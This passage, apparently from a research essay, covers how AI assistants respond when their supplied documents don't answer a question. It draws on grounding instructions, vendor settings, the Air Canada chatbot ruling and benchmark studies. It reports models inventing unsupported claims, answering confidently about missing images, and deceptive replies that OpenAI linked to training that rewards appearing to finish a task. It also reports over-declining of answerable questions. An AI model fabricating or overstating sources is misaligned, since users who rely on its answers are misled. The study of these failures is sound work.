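The question about statutory leave is much closer to the coding question than to the sports news, because it is plainly HR business. Both documents therefore lean towards answering it, though also against inventing a figure for full pay. But their examples are about which topics an assistant should cover, and the firm hasn't said which sources it should use. A firm could be happy for its assistant to discuss maternity leave and still want every figure to come from the handbook.

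The 2026 revision describes the difficulty well but doesn't resolve it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The passage applies this to operators' instructions too. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, such as the HR instruction that doesn't cover failed sources. He summarises the advice for ambiguous requests as covering all the bases where possible, which favours a mixed answer.

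The scoring rule from the previous section can include the operator's wishes. Let q be the chance that the operator would have objected to any answer from memory, and deduct 1 point for going against that wish. With k = 4 and a flag that catches half of the wrong answers, the 52-week answer scores 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 before this deduction and 0.85 − q after it. The answer is worth giving unless the assistant is more than 85% sure that the operator would object. An answer with only a 0.7 chance of being right scores 0.1 − q, so it isn't worth giving if the chance of an objection is above 10%. When the operator hasn't said whether to answer from memory, the assistant can therefore reasonably give well-known public facts with a flag, but not its best guesses.

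An operator can avoid all this by adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions. It shouldn't rely on the published rules alone, because OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### What to write in the instruction

OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) offers developers alternative instructions for whether a model may draw on its own knowledge. The strict version tells the model to use only the documents provided and, if they don't contain the answer, to reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists. The permissive version tells it to use the documents by default, but allows some of its own knowledge when the question needs other basic knowledge and the model is confident.

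Both wordings have weaknesses when applied to the HR assistant. The strict wording supplies one refusal for the whole question. If the handbook covered full pay but not the legal length of leave, a model might give that refusal and omit the half it could answer. The permissive wording sets sensible conditions but doesn't require the model to say which parts came from memory. An operator who copies it permits silent fallback, perhaps unintentionally.

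Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026) lists dedicated OpenAI guides of this kind for eight models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, with upgrade instructions for the newest. An operator that changes models should therefore expect to revisit its wording as well as retest it.

Anthropic's guidance on reducing hallucinations recommends telling Claude to use only the supplied documents and not its general knowledge. It also recommends explicitly allowing Claude to say that it doesn't know, and having it copy out exact quotations from long documents before answering. Quoting makes gaps easier to notice, because a model that can't find a sentence about full pay to quote has a concrete reason to say that the pages don't cover it.

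Google's guide for Gemini 3, from late 2025, contains the strictest wording of the three. Its template bars the model from using its own knowledge or common sense and from inferring anything. It also tells the model to treat details missing from the context as completely untruthful and unsupported. "Unsupported" is right, but "untruthful" could lead the model to deny something only because the sources omit it, such as by claiming that the firm offers no enhanced pay. The guide also warns that blanket bans such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic logic or arithmetic, and advises operators to permit deductions from the supplied text while excluding outside knowledge. That advice suits most handbooks better, because an employee may need the assistant to add six weeks to a start date.

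An operator that wants flagged answers could write, for example: "Answer from the handbook pages. If they don't cover part of a question, say which part. You may then add a well-known public fact if you are confident of it, but say that it isn't from the handbook and where to check it. Never supply our own terms from general knowledge." The last sentence is the most important, because a plausible guess about the firm's terms would do the most harm. The next section covers whether models obey such instructions.

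### The choice as a product setting

Many operators never write such an instruction because the product they buy already includes one. Vendors' documentation from 2025 shows that the defaults differ, even within one company.

| Product | Control | Default in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | A switch that lets the agent use general knowledge | On |
| Azure OpenAI On Your Data | An option to limit responses to the operator's data | Limited |
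| Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases | An editable prompt template | Search results only |

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building assistants without much programming. If a firm uploaded its handbook there and kept the default setting, its assistant could answer from the model's memory. In Azure OpenAI On Your Data, an older service for software developers, the default setting would instead instruct the model to use only the documents. Microsoft described that option as "encouraging" the model to use only the operator's data, which is accurate because the option adds an instruction but cannot block facts the model remembers.

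Amazon's default template tells the model to answer using only the search results, to say so if it can't find an exact answer in them, and not to accept a fact just because the user asserts it. Operators can rewrite the template. Amazon also sells a separate check that scores how well the retrieved text supports the model's finished reply and blocks replies that score below a threshold set by the operator. The check is closer to enforcement than an instruction is. But like Mohammadi's scoring, it could penalise a true "52 weeks" that the model flags as coming from memory, as well as an invented policy.

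Google's Vertex AI Search, a search service for company documents, makes the decision earlier. Operators can set it to withhold a written answer when the retrieved content has low relevance to the question, and the user then sees a short notice and the search results. This test would catch a search that returned pages about parking. It would probably let through a page such as the handbook's "Maternity leave", which is relevant but doesn't answer the question.

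Users of NotebookLM, Google's research notebook, usually choose their own sources. Google presents the product as grounded in those sources and has added a tool that finds new ones on the web. If the sources lack a fact, the user can add one that contains it and ask again, so the answer comes from a source instead of the model's memory. An HR assistant could similarly offer to consult the government's website.

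The existence of such controls suggests that vendors' customers disagree, and they have good reasons to. A firm whose assistant answers questions about the firm's own terms may prefer a refusal to any figure it hasn't approved. A company running a study assistant may want it to fill gaps in a student's notes from general knowledge and label those additions, so that the student knows what the lecturer taught. Some operators would rather have no labels, because repeated remarks about missing documents make a product feel broken. That preference is the hardest to defend when users think every answer comes from the documents, because the smoother experience then depends on users not knowing that some answers don't.

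### Declining before an answer exists

All of these controls still let a language model determine the final answer, which Wu argues is a mistake for some products. The central rule of Wu's template-matching tool is that any component that can fabricate information may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns.

In practice, a language model interprets what the user typed and asks for any missing details. Ordinary software, without a language model, then checks whether the result is a question the system can answer. If it is, the system shows the question to the user in plain words. The software turns the question into a database query and fetches the value only after the user confirms it, and the model then only writes a sentence around that value. If the question has no match, the system suggests the nearest ones it can answer. If the model misinterprets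 the user, the user has a chance to notice before any number appears, and correcting it takes another turn.

Wu contrasts this with statistical abstention, where a system writes a candidate answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Database researchers have long studied systems that decline before writing any answer. A 2003 paper by Popescu and colleagues defined a class of questions that a system could answer with guaranteed correctness, and had the system refuse the rest. Wu argues for keeping the rule even though models are now much better, citing later tests with company databases. A leading system solved 91.2% of tasks on the original Spider benchmark, which uses relatively simple databases, but 21.3% on Spider 2.0, which is built from real industrial databases. One reason given is that private database layouts don't appear in training data. A firm's maternity terms don't either,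 so a model can't remember them.

Wu gives less evidence for the design itself. The account draws on a system built at Apple between 2021 and 2024 and omits all figures on accuracy, speed and use. It shows that a team could build such a tool and keep it running for two years, but readers can't tell how many wrong answers the tool prevented or how many useful questions it rejected.

For the HR assistant, the design would mean storing approved values such as "weeks at full pay" in a table and using the model only to identify which one the employee wants. The table could also include the legal length of leave, with a link to the government's page and a review date. This is a good option for any public fact that employees ask about often, because the operator enters it once and the assistant can then answer from a source instead of from memory. For questions that nobody foresaw, the assistant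 would still have to either decline or answer from memory.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

The best-known ruling on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy, set out on a page that the chatbot's reply had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

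The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the company's website. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

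Linking to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. An assistant that gives a wrong figure with a link to the handbook beneath it would be in a similar position. Readers can't tell from a link alone that the answer might not match the page, so a link is a poor substitute for a flag.

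A later US case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), had a different outcome. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT at first replied that it couldn't open the link, but when Riehl tried again, it produced a summary that included an invented accusation that a radio host, Mark Walters, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled against him, partly because ChatGPT had given warnings about its limits, Riehl had soon established that the accusation was false, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

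A disclaimer does not necessarily remove liability. Moffatt was a customer who asked an airline about its own fares and spent money because of the answer. Walters had not relied on an answer himself, but sued over damage to his reputation after Riehl, a journalist, used a general chatbot. The decisions come from different countries, and the tribunal's doesn't bind other courts. But what the reader could reasonably believe mattered in both, and a clear flag on a particular answer changes that more than a general warning at the bottom of the screen.

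In Moffatt's case, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody can tell from the decision whether a language model made the policy up or somebody had entered the wrong text. The chatbot's statement resembles the riskiest kind of memory answer, a confident but unsupported account of a company's own terms. It is not much like an assistant telling an employee from memory that "statutory leave is 52 weeks". If that is true and applies to the employee, the assistant has not misrepresented anything, even if it broke an instruction to answer only from the documents. But a faithful quotation from an outdated handbook could still mislead her into a decision that costs her money. An operator worried about liability therefore has to keep the handbook current as well as restrict the assistant to it.

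## What do models do when their documents fall short?

Early tests suggested that giving a model documents makes it less likely to decline a question. In 2024, Joren and colleagues asked leading models questions from public datasets, with and without documents, and used another model to sort the replies into right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o.

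They suggest that any document, useful or not, makes a model more confident. These percentages can't confirm that, because some of the documents contained the answer, and a model given the answer should stop declining. Gemini's 100% also looks more like a reaction to the prompt than a series of judgements about what the model knew.

Better evidence comes from the questions with insufficient context, where the documents lacked something needed for a definite answer. Every model answered many of these questions wrongly when it should have declined. Claude declined more often than GPT-4o and Gemini but got fewer questions right. Gemma 27B, the smallest model, gave far more wrong answers than the others on two of the three datasets.

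### Right answers from insufficient documents

Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Memory can't explain all of these correct answers, because models still got many such questions right after Joren and colleagues set aside the ones the models could answer without documents.

Some of the rest were lucky guesses. For example, when asked for the spouse of a cast member from a film with a large cast, the model happened to choose the person in the answer key. In other cases, the documents supplied one part of the answer and the model remembered or inferred the other. A few contexts labelled insufficient may have been sufficient, since the automatic labeller agreed with human labels on only 93% of a 115-question test set.

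The cases where a model combines documents with memory matter most to an operator. A handbook page might help a model identify which kind of leave an employee means and then correctly recall its legal length. Without the page, the model would have confused two kinds of leave. Testing its memory without documents would therefore underestimate how often it is right in use. Misleading or irrelevant pages can make a model get wrong what it would otherwise recall correctly, so the operator needs to estimate the chance of a right answer with realistic documents in the prompt.

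### What one added instruction changes

The HR firm's standing instructions introduced the handbook pages but didn't specify whether the assistant could go beyond them. In November 2026, Mohammadi tested nearly the same situation, telling each model only that it was an advisory assistant and that reference material followed. Every question had three parts, such as whether a migrant to the UK must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered too. The material covered one, two or all three parts. Five scenarios with six patterns of coverage each made 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each case five times.

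Mohammadi also put traps in the partial material. One version said that the migrant must pay the surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but left out what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that the whole family gets free healthcare, but the material doesn't support that.

A judge model then gave each part of each reply one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Does the material cover this part? | What the model did |
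|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Answered from the material alone |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | Answered, but added an unsupported claim |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | Left the part unanswered |
| Correct withholding | No | Made no claim |
| Unsupported claim | No | Made a claim anyway |
| Refusal | Either | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

Mohammadi reran the whole test with one more sentence in the prompt. It told the model to answer only from the material and, if the material did not cover part of the question, to say so instead of using its own knowledge.

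| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |

Both models filled most of the gaps without the instruction but nearly stopped when given it. The high figures therefore reflect their default behavior, not an inability to hold back. An operator who leaves out the instruction is in practice allowing answers from memory, whether or not the firm meant to.

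Mohammadi's scoring also counts claims that are true or hedged, so the 71% and 90% are not error rates. The rate varied with the subject. Haiku filled 40% of the gaps in questions about a spouse's and children's rights but 97% in questions about automating job applications, where it is easy to add plausible details from general knowledge. The 40% and 97% are each based on only about 40 uncovered parts.

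Other small models respond to instructions similarly. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt told the models to use only the supplied passages, and one version added an instruction to decline if the passages lacked enough information. When Setiawan gave them five passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, the models with this added instruction answered about 1% of questions or fewer. The required reply format probably helped, because it had a field where the model had to enter either "answer" or "abstain".

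The instruction makes models withhold some useful answers. In Mohammadi's test, Llama left 7% of the covered parts unanswered. In Setiawan's, adding the rule about declining lowered the share of questions that models answered from good passages from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers that disappeared, about 205 (54.2%) were wrong and 173 (45.8%) were right. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, but it barely breaks even if the harm is no greater than the good. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar loss in their *Minecraft* questions, where a prompt limiting models to the retrieved passages made them decline many questions whose answers were in the wiki.

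### Overstating the source

Once the models had the instruction, they rarely brought in new facts. Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. In one case, the material required "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract", but the model told the user that explicit consent was necessary. Many of these errors occurred when the model reduced a qualified statement to a yes or no, which users often ask for.

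Telling the model to use only the documents doesn't directly address this fault, because the model did start from them. A reader who checks the source will find a passage on the right subject with most of the same words, and may not notice that the answer left out "such as".

Estimates of how often models overstate depend heavily on the judge. Mohammadi first used Haiku as the judge, then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same replies. With the instruction in place, Haiku found added claims in 2% of its own covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while Sonnet found them in 17% and 19%, respectively.

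Changing the judge also removed the measured difference between the two models. Without the instruction, Haiku as judge scored its own answers 10 percentage points above Llama's for handling parts correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 19 points. With Sonnet as judge, Haiku scored 2 points below Llama, with an interval from 11 points below to 8 above. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own writing, since Sonnet's count of added claims in the uninstructed replies exceeded Haiku's by 31 points for Haiku's answers and by 15 for Llama's. But the two models write differently, and Mohammadi notes that the data can't separate self-preference from general leniency.

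Human labels did not settle the matter. Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 parts in the first sample, but on only 18 in the second, after "answer plus claim" was added as a verdict. Five of those twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's own mistakes. In the last sample, with clearer rules, Mohammadi agreed with Haiku on 20 parts and with Sonnet on 22. People and models could tell whether a reply had answered the question, but both struggled to tell a faithful answer from a slightly inflated one.

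A standard automatic score, RAGAS faithfulness, did no better. It measures the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports. It marked down all twenty replies Mohammadi tested, including five that Mohammadi considered clean, partly because the supplied text doesn't support a statement like "I don't have that information". Such a tool would penalise the HR assistant for correctly declining to guess at full pay.

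The instruction still reduces unsupported claims when a different judge scores the answers. By Sonnet's count, unsupported claims on parts the documents didn't cover fell from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The pilot is small, with 30 cases by one author, and provides little evidence about larger models. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain drops this large, though it could easily explain the ranking of the two models.

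### When neither the documents nor memory has the answer

Mohammadi's models might have known the answers that the material left out. But an assistant that answers the question about weeks at full pay can only guess. Thakur and colleagues built *DeclineCraft* (October 2026) to test this situation, using facts newer than the documents and, as far as they could tell, the models' training.

The models could search only the March 2025 version of the *Minecraft* wiki, which had 2,642 pages. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned features from pages created later, such as copper horse armour. The older pages contained the answers to the other 700. Each question began with a short scene from the older game, so a search would return familiar pages that looked relevant. The models could use both the retrieved passages and their memory. For the 300 unanswerable questions, a reply counted as correct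 only if the model admitted that the information was missing.

The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without a "thinking" mode that writes out reasoning before the answer, for a total of 40 combinations of model and setting. They ran each combination with no retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated retrieval, in which the model could request up to two more searches if it judged the passages insufficient.

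| Average across the 40 combinations | No retrieval | One search | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correctly declined | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave some other answer | about 50% | about 30% | about 36% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy score | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

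After one search, the models declined more of the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones, probably because the retrieved pages made missing information easier to detect. For example, a model working from a vague memory of horse armour may give a number, but if it has just retrieved a list of the other types, it can detect that copper isn't on it.

Further searches undid part of the gain. Models correctly declined significantly less often in 30 of the 40 combinations, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. When asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B at first declined correctly. After more searching, it found a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube, and answered from that. An HR assistant could make the same mistake if a second search for "enhanced maternity pay" brought up the firm's terms for enhanced sick pay.

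The amount of text may explain part of the drop. In a comparison of eleven models, the models correctly declined to answer an average of 56.8% of the time with five passages from one search, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. Repeated retrieval also changed the search terms and prompted the models to consider whether their passages were enough to answer, which is different from considering whether to answer at all. The experiment can't separate these causes. Rewriting the query and reordering the results also lowered the average, from 54.7% to 49.8% across twelve models, though few of the changes for individual models were statistically significant.

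Models can sometimes guess the answers to "unanswerable" questions. When Thakur and colleagues asked the models the 300 questions without documents, the best performer scored 19.8%. Its published training cutoff was June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have relied on older rules of the game, perhaps by assuming that a new copper tool would behave like an iron one. The scoring still counted these answers as failures to decline. That suits an assistant whose wrong answers do serious harm, but the threshold rule would be more lenient toward a guess that has good odds and that the model labels as a guess.

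### Premise denial and the effect of thinking

Without retrieval, models said the thing in the question didn't exist almost twice as often as they admitted not knowing about it. After one search, most model families admitted not knowing more often than they denied its existence, but Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next still denied it more often. A denial is particularly unhelpful to the employee asking about full pay, because it sounds like an answer and gives her no reason to check her contract.

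Thinking made the problem worse when models had no documents. In the thirteen models that could run with thinking on or off, turning it on lowered how often they correctly declined to answer by 14 percentage points on average. The drop was significant for eight models, and none showed a significant rise. Across 3,404 matched pairs of replies, 372 changed from admissions of ignorance to denials when thinking was turned on, and only 51 changed the other way. A model that reasons through what it remembers about horse armour and finds no copper may conclude that there isn't any.

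With one search, thinking made models decline correctly only 0.9 points less often on average, because gains in some models nearly offset losses in others. The six Qwen3 models declined correctly 11.6 points more often with thinking on, and the other seven did so 11.6 points less often. An operator therefore can't assume that a reasoning mode will make an assistant more careful about gaps, and would need to test the model it plans to use with thinking on and off.

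These results count a denial as a failure. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as declining instead, the findings about retrieval held, but those about thinking changed. The stricter scoring is better for most assistants, because a denial without evidence is an unsupported claim even if it happens to be true.

Across 20 open models, larger models were more accurate on answerable questions (a rank correlation of +0.60), but size had no significant link with how often they correctly declined to answer (−0.24). Correct declining also had no significant link with release date across all 27 models (−0.16). Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest relationship with size, and the commercial models tested were all smaller versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Still, a buyer can't assume that a model with a high knowledge score will recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

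With one search, the rate of correct declining varied widely between models, from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Gemini's rate was high partly because it was cautious about all questions, and it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones. Three models fine-tuned to decline also gave up answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B, also with thinking off, did better overall, correctly declining 83.3% while attempting 95.7% of the answerable questions. It had helped check the questions when the test was built, which may have given it some advantage.

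### Does retrieval make models decline more or less?

Joren and colleagues found that documents made models decline less, and Thakur and colleagues found the opposite. Separating answerable from unanswerable questions resolves much of the conflict. All of Joren's questions had answers, and the rates of 84.1% and 52% combine cases where the documents contained the answer with cases where they didn't. *DeclineCraft* shows the same pattern as Joren's results on its answerable questions, where declining fell from 9.4% without retrieval to 2.7% with one search. Declining rose only on questions that no available source could answer.

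Adding retrieval to the same models can therefore raise or lower the overall share of questions they decline. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions to an assistant have answers in its documents. At the *DeclineCraft* rates, adding retrieval would lower the number it declines from about 10 to about 5. If only 50 had answers, the number would rise from about 13 to about 30. A firm whose assistant declines less after an upgrade can't tell from that figure whether the assistant has become more useful or more reckless.

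The mix of questions does not fully explain the difference. Joren and colleagues labelled 55.4% of the questions in one of their datasets as having insufficient context, so one might have expected documents to make models decline more often there. But those questions concerned facts in public text, which the models could often complete from memory or from clues in the passages. *DeclineCraft* removed both. The rates of declining without documents also differed greatly. Gemini 1.5 Pro already declined every question without documents, so it could not have declined more with them.

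In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a study from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested a model with useless documents, including on questions it could answer from memory. To identify those questions, they first asked Qwen-2.5-7B each of a set of short factual questions many times without documents. They then repeated the questions with ten passages that a search ranked highly but that did not help.

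| Qwen-2.5-7B | No passages | Ten irrelevant passages | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions declined | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Answers given that were right | 41.1% | 16.8% | 86.3% |
| Replies that were right or properly declined | 42.7% | 29.0% | 86.3% |

The irrelevant passages led the model to decline more than a third of the questions it could have answered. They did not make it better at choosing which questions to decline, since only about half of its refusals were for questions it couldn't have answered, and the answers it still gave were right less often. Including one relevant passage among the ten stopped the refusals entirely.

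So whether models answer appears to depend more on whether the passages look as though they contain the answer than on what the models can recall. This works well for *DeclineCraft*'s questions, where an answer missing from the passages is unavailable, but badly for the employee's question about statutory leave. If the search returns pages about parking and pensions, a model may decline to give a figure it could recall correctly. Qwen-2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may separate the two signals better, but an operator who wants flagged answers from memory should test for over-declining as well as invented facts.

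### Misleading passages

If models look for passages that seem to contain the answer, a passage with a wrong answer should mislead them. Setiawan tested this by editing real passages. One question asked who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", and the original passage named Tami Lynn. Setiawan replaced her name throughout with Anne Archer, left the rest of the biography unchanged, and placed the passage among four others that lacked the answer. This kind of edit worked for 532 of the study's 1,000 questions, so Setiawan could compare missing and misleading evidence on the same questions.

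Models that almost never answered when the evidence was missing still answered 41.6% of the misleading cases on average, even with the explicit rule about declining. The rate ranged from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted name or fact, and only 3% gave the true one. Prompting the models to first consider whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the average rate only slightly, to 37.8%.

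Such instructions direct a model to check whether its passages contain an answer, and the edited passage did contain one. Like the old handbook page, it counts as sufficient context even though it is wrong. The models did better on questions that required combining two passages, perhaps because changing a name in one passage broke its connection to the other and left a visible inconsistency.

Setiawan applied a demanding standard, scoring every answer in these cases as a failure, even the few that were right. Without documents, the models answered only 12.0% of the edited questions correctly, so they usually had no knowledge of their own that might have revealed the edit. A person who knew nothing about the song and read the same passage would also have named Anne Archer. The result shows that an instruction to decline gives no protection against bad documents, but it is weaker evidence that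 the models reasoned poorly about the text they were given.

Setiawan also tried comparing the passages with the model's memory. The model answered once with the passages and once without, and the system declined if the model was confident in its remembered answer but the two answers disagreed. This cut the share of questions answered from misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the share answered from good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%, because the remembered answer was often wrong or was the same answer in different words. A variant used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 14.0% of the questions with misleading passages and 54.7% of those with good passages, but it failed when the model's memory contained the same mistake as the passage.

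Neither check would help with the firm's own terms. If the search returns only the old handbook, which gives eight weeks at full pay, the model has no memory of the current twelve weeks to compare it with. Setiawan's design accepts the passage's answer when the model has no confident remembered answer, so the employee would get the outdated figure, supported by a genuine quotation.

### Missing files and rigid formats

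A missing file should be the easiest failure to notice, because the prompt contains nothing that resembles an answer. OpenAI tests whether models notice by deleting the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measuring how often they answer anyway. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The announcement suggests that training can produce such answers, because a model may earn a high reward by appearing to have completed a task.

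The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported results for two later models, separating prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", from more flexible ones.

| Answered although the image was missing | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |

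The December figures may not be directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because OpenAI had changed how it divided the prompts. But the two later models took the same test, and the newer one did much worse. OpenAI attributes part of this to a conflict between following instructions and declining. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instructions, even when a prompt permitted only an integer and so ruled out answering "I can't see the image".

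The payroll program that accepts only a number from the HR assistant creates the same conflict. A model that follows formats faithfully, which developers usually consider an improvement, may be more likely to invent a figure unless the operator explicitly allows it to leave the field empty.

Format explains only part of the decline in performance. Even with lenient requirements, GPT-5.2 answered 54% of the questions about missing images, 20 points more than GPT-5.1. The decline did not occur with every kind of missing source. When OpenAI made every call to the browsing tool return an error, the two models misrepresented what had happened at almost the same rate, 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. An error message is direct evidence that something went wrong, whereas the only sign of a deleted image is a question that refers to it. A system can give the model a similar warning by stating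 plainly in the prompt that an upload failed.

OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary ChatGPT traffic found that deceptive replies fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, even though the newer model was worse at detecting a missing image. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these results may no longer describe its current ones. They still show that a model upgrade can reverse an earlier gain even when the developer's overall measures improve.

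## How do people react to refusals, hedges and labelled answers?

Flagging an answer as coming from memory lowers the confidence an assistant needs to give it only if readers act on wrong flagged answers less often than on right ones. The relevant experiments with people measure three different things. Trust is an attitude, such as believing that an assistant is accurate. Reliance is behaviour, such as using its answer. A correct decision is one that turns out right, whether or not the person followed the assistant. An employee could distrust the HR assistant's answer of "52 weeks", rely on it anyway because she is in a hurry, and still plan her leave correctly because the figure is true.

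### Confident answers and "I don't know"

An employee who doesn't know how much leave she can take would normally look it up or ask someone, but a confident answer may stop her. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from a language model. The researchers had picked questions that the model almost always got wrong.

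In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The researchers then repeated the test on 310 new people with pre-recorded AI answers, because the live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. This time the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone requesting it, and the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it.

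In an experiment with 812 people, participants who had neither AI nor money at stake got 28% of the questions right, declined to answer 17% and got 55% wrong. With AI, participants got 10% right, declined to answer 1% and got 89% wrong. Wrong answers therefore rose by 34 percentage points, of which 16 came from fewer refusals and 18 from fewer right answers. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

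Other participants in the same experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI slightly less often and were more accurate than AI users with no money at stake, but still declined only 2% of the time. At the reported rates, the average person lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

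Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and someone with no idea what colour the turtle is has some reason to accept an answer from a source that seems well informed. It is harder to excuse the right answers that participants lost by following the advice. No group saw an AI that hedged or declined on purpose, so the experiments show what an unflagged wrong answer can do, but not how much a flag would help or what happens when the AI is usually right.

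### Refusals

People dislike refusals more than answers they suspect are wrong. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States prepared replies to 18 general questions. Everyone saw both correct and invented answers. Four of the five groups also saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason. The reason given was that the AI had found conflicting information or too little relevant information, which is close to what an assistant might tell a user after a failed search.

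Participants gave refusals without a reason an average of about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 when refusals were rare but only to 1.41 when they were more frequent, and the second increase was not statistically significant. Participants rated answers nearly two points higher than refusals on average. They preferred even invented answers to refusals, although they recognised that these were less accurate than the correct ones.

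Yet the five groups gave the system as a whole similar ratings, except that participants who strongly disliked uncertainty gave lower ratings to systems that refused to answer. These participants were also worse at telling correct answers from invented ones, so more guesses would please the readers least able to spot a bad one. An operator that judges its assistant by thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of each reply could easily end up rewarding guesses. However, the participants had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, unlike an employee planning her leave.

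Nahar and colleagues found no sign that admitting gaps makes an assistant's other answers more credible. Participants rated those answers as no more accurate when the system sometimes refused.

Refusals can still affect whether people take later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. They told one group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, then had it withhold advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

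Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance was 53.3% in the group that had experienced refusals and 38.2% in the group that hadn't. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers think skilled users found the AI less tiring when it sometimes gave no advice. Alternatively, skilled users in the group without refusals may have become less receptive because the AI kept questioning their choices. On the two decisions where the other group got no advice, it told them to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. Either way, an HR officer and a new employee may react differently to the same refusal, which is one reason to let users choose the fallback.

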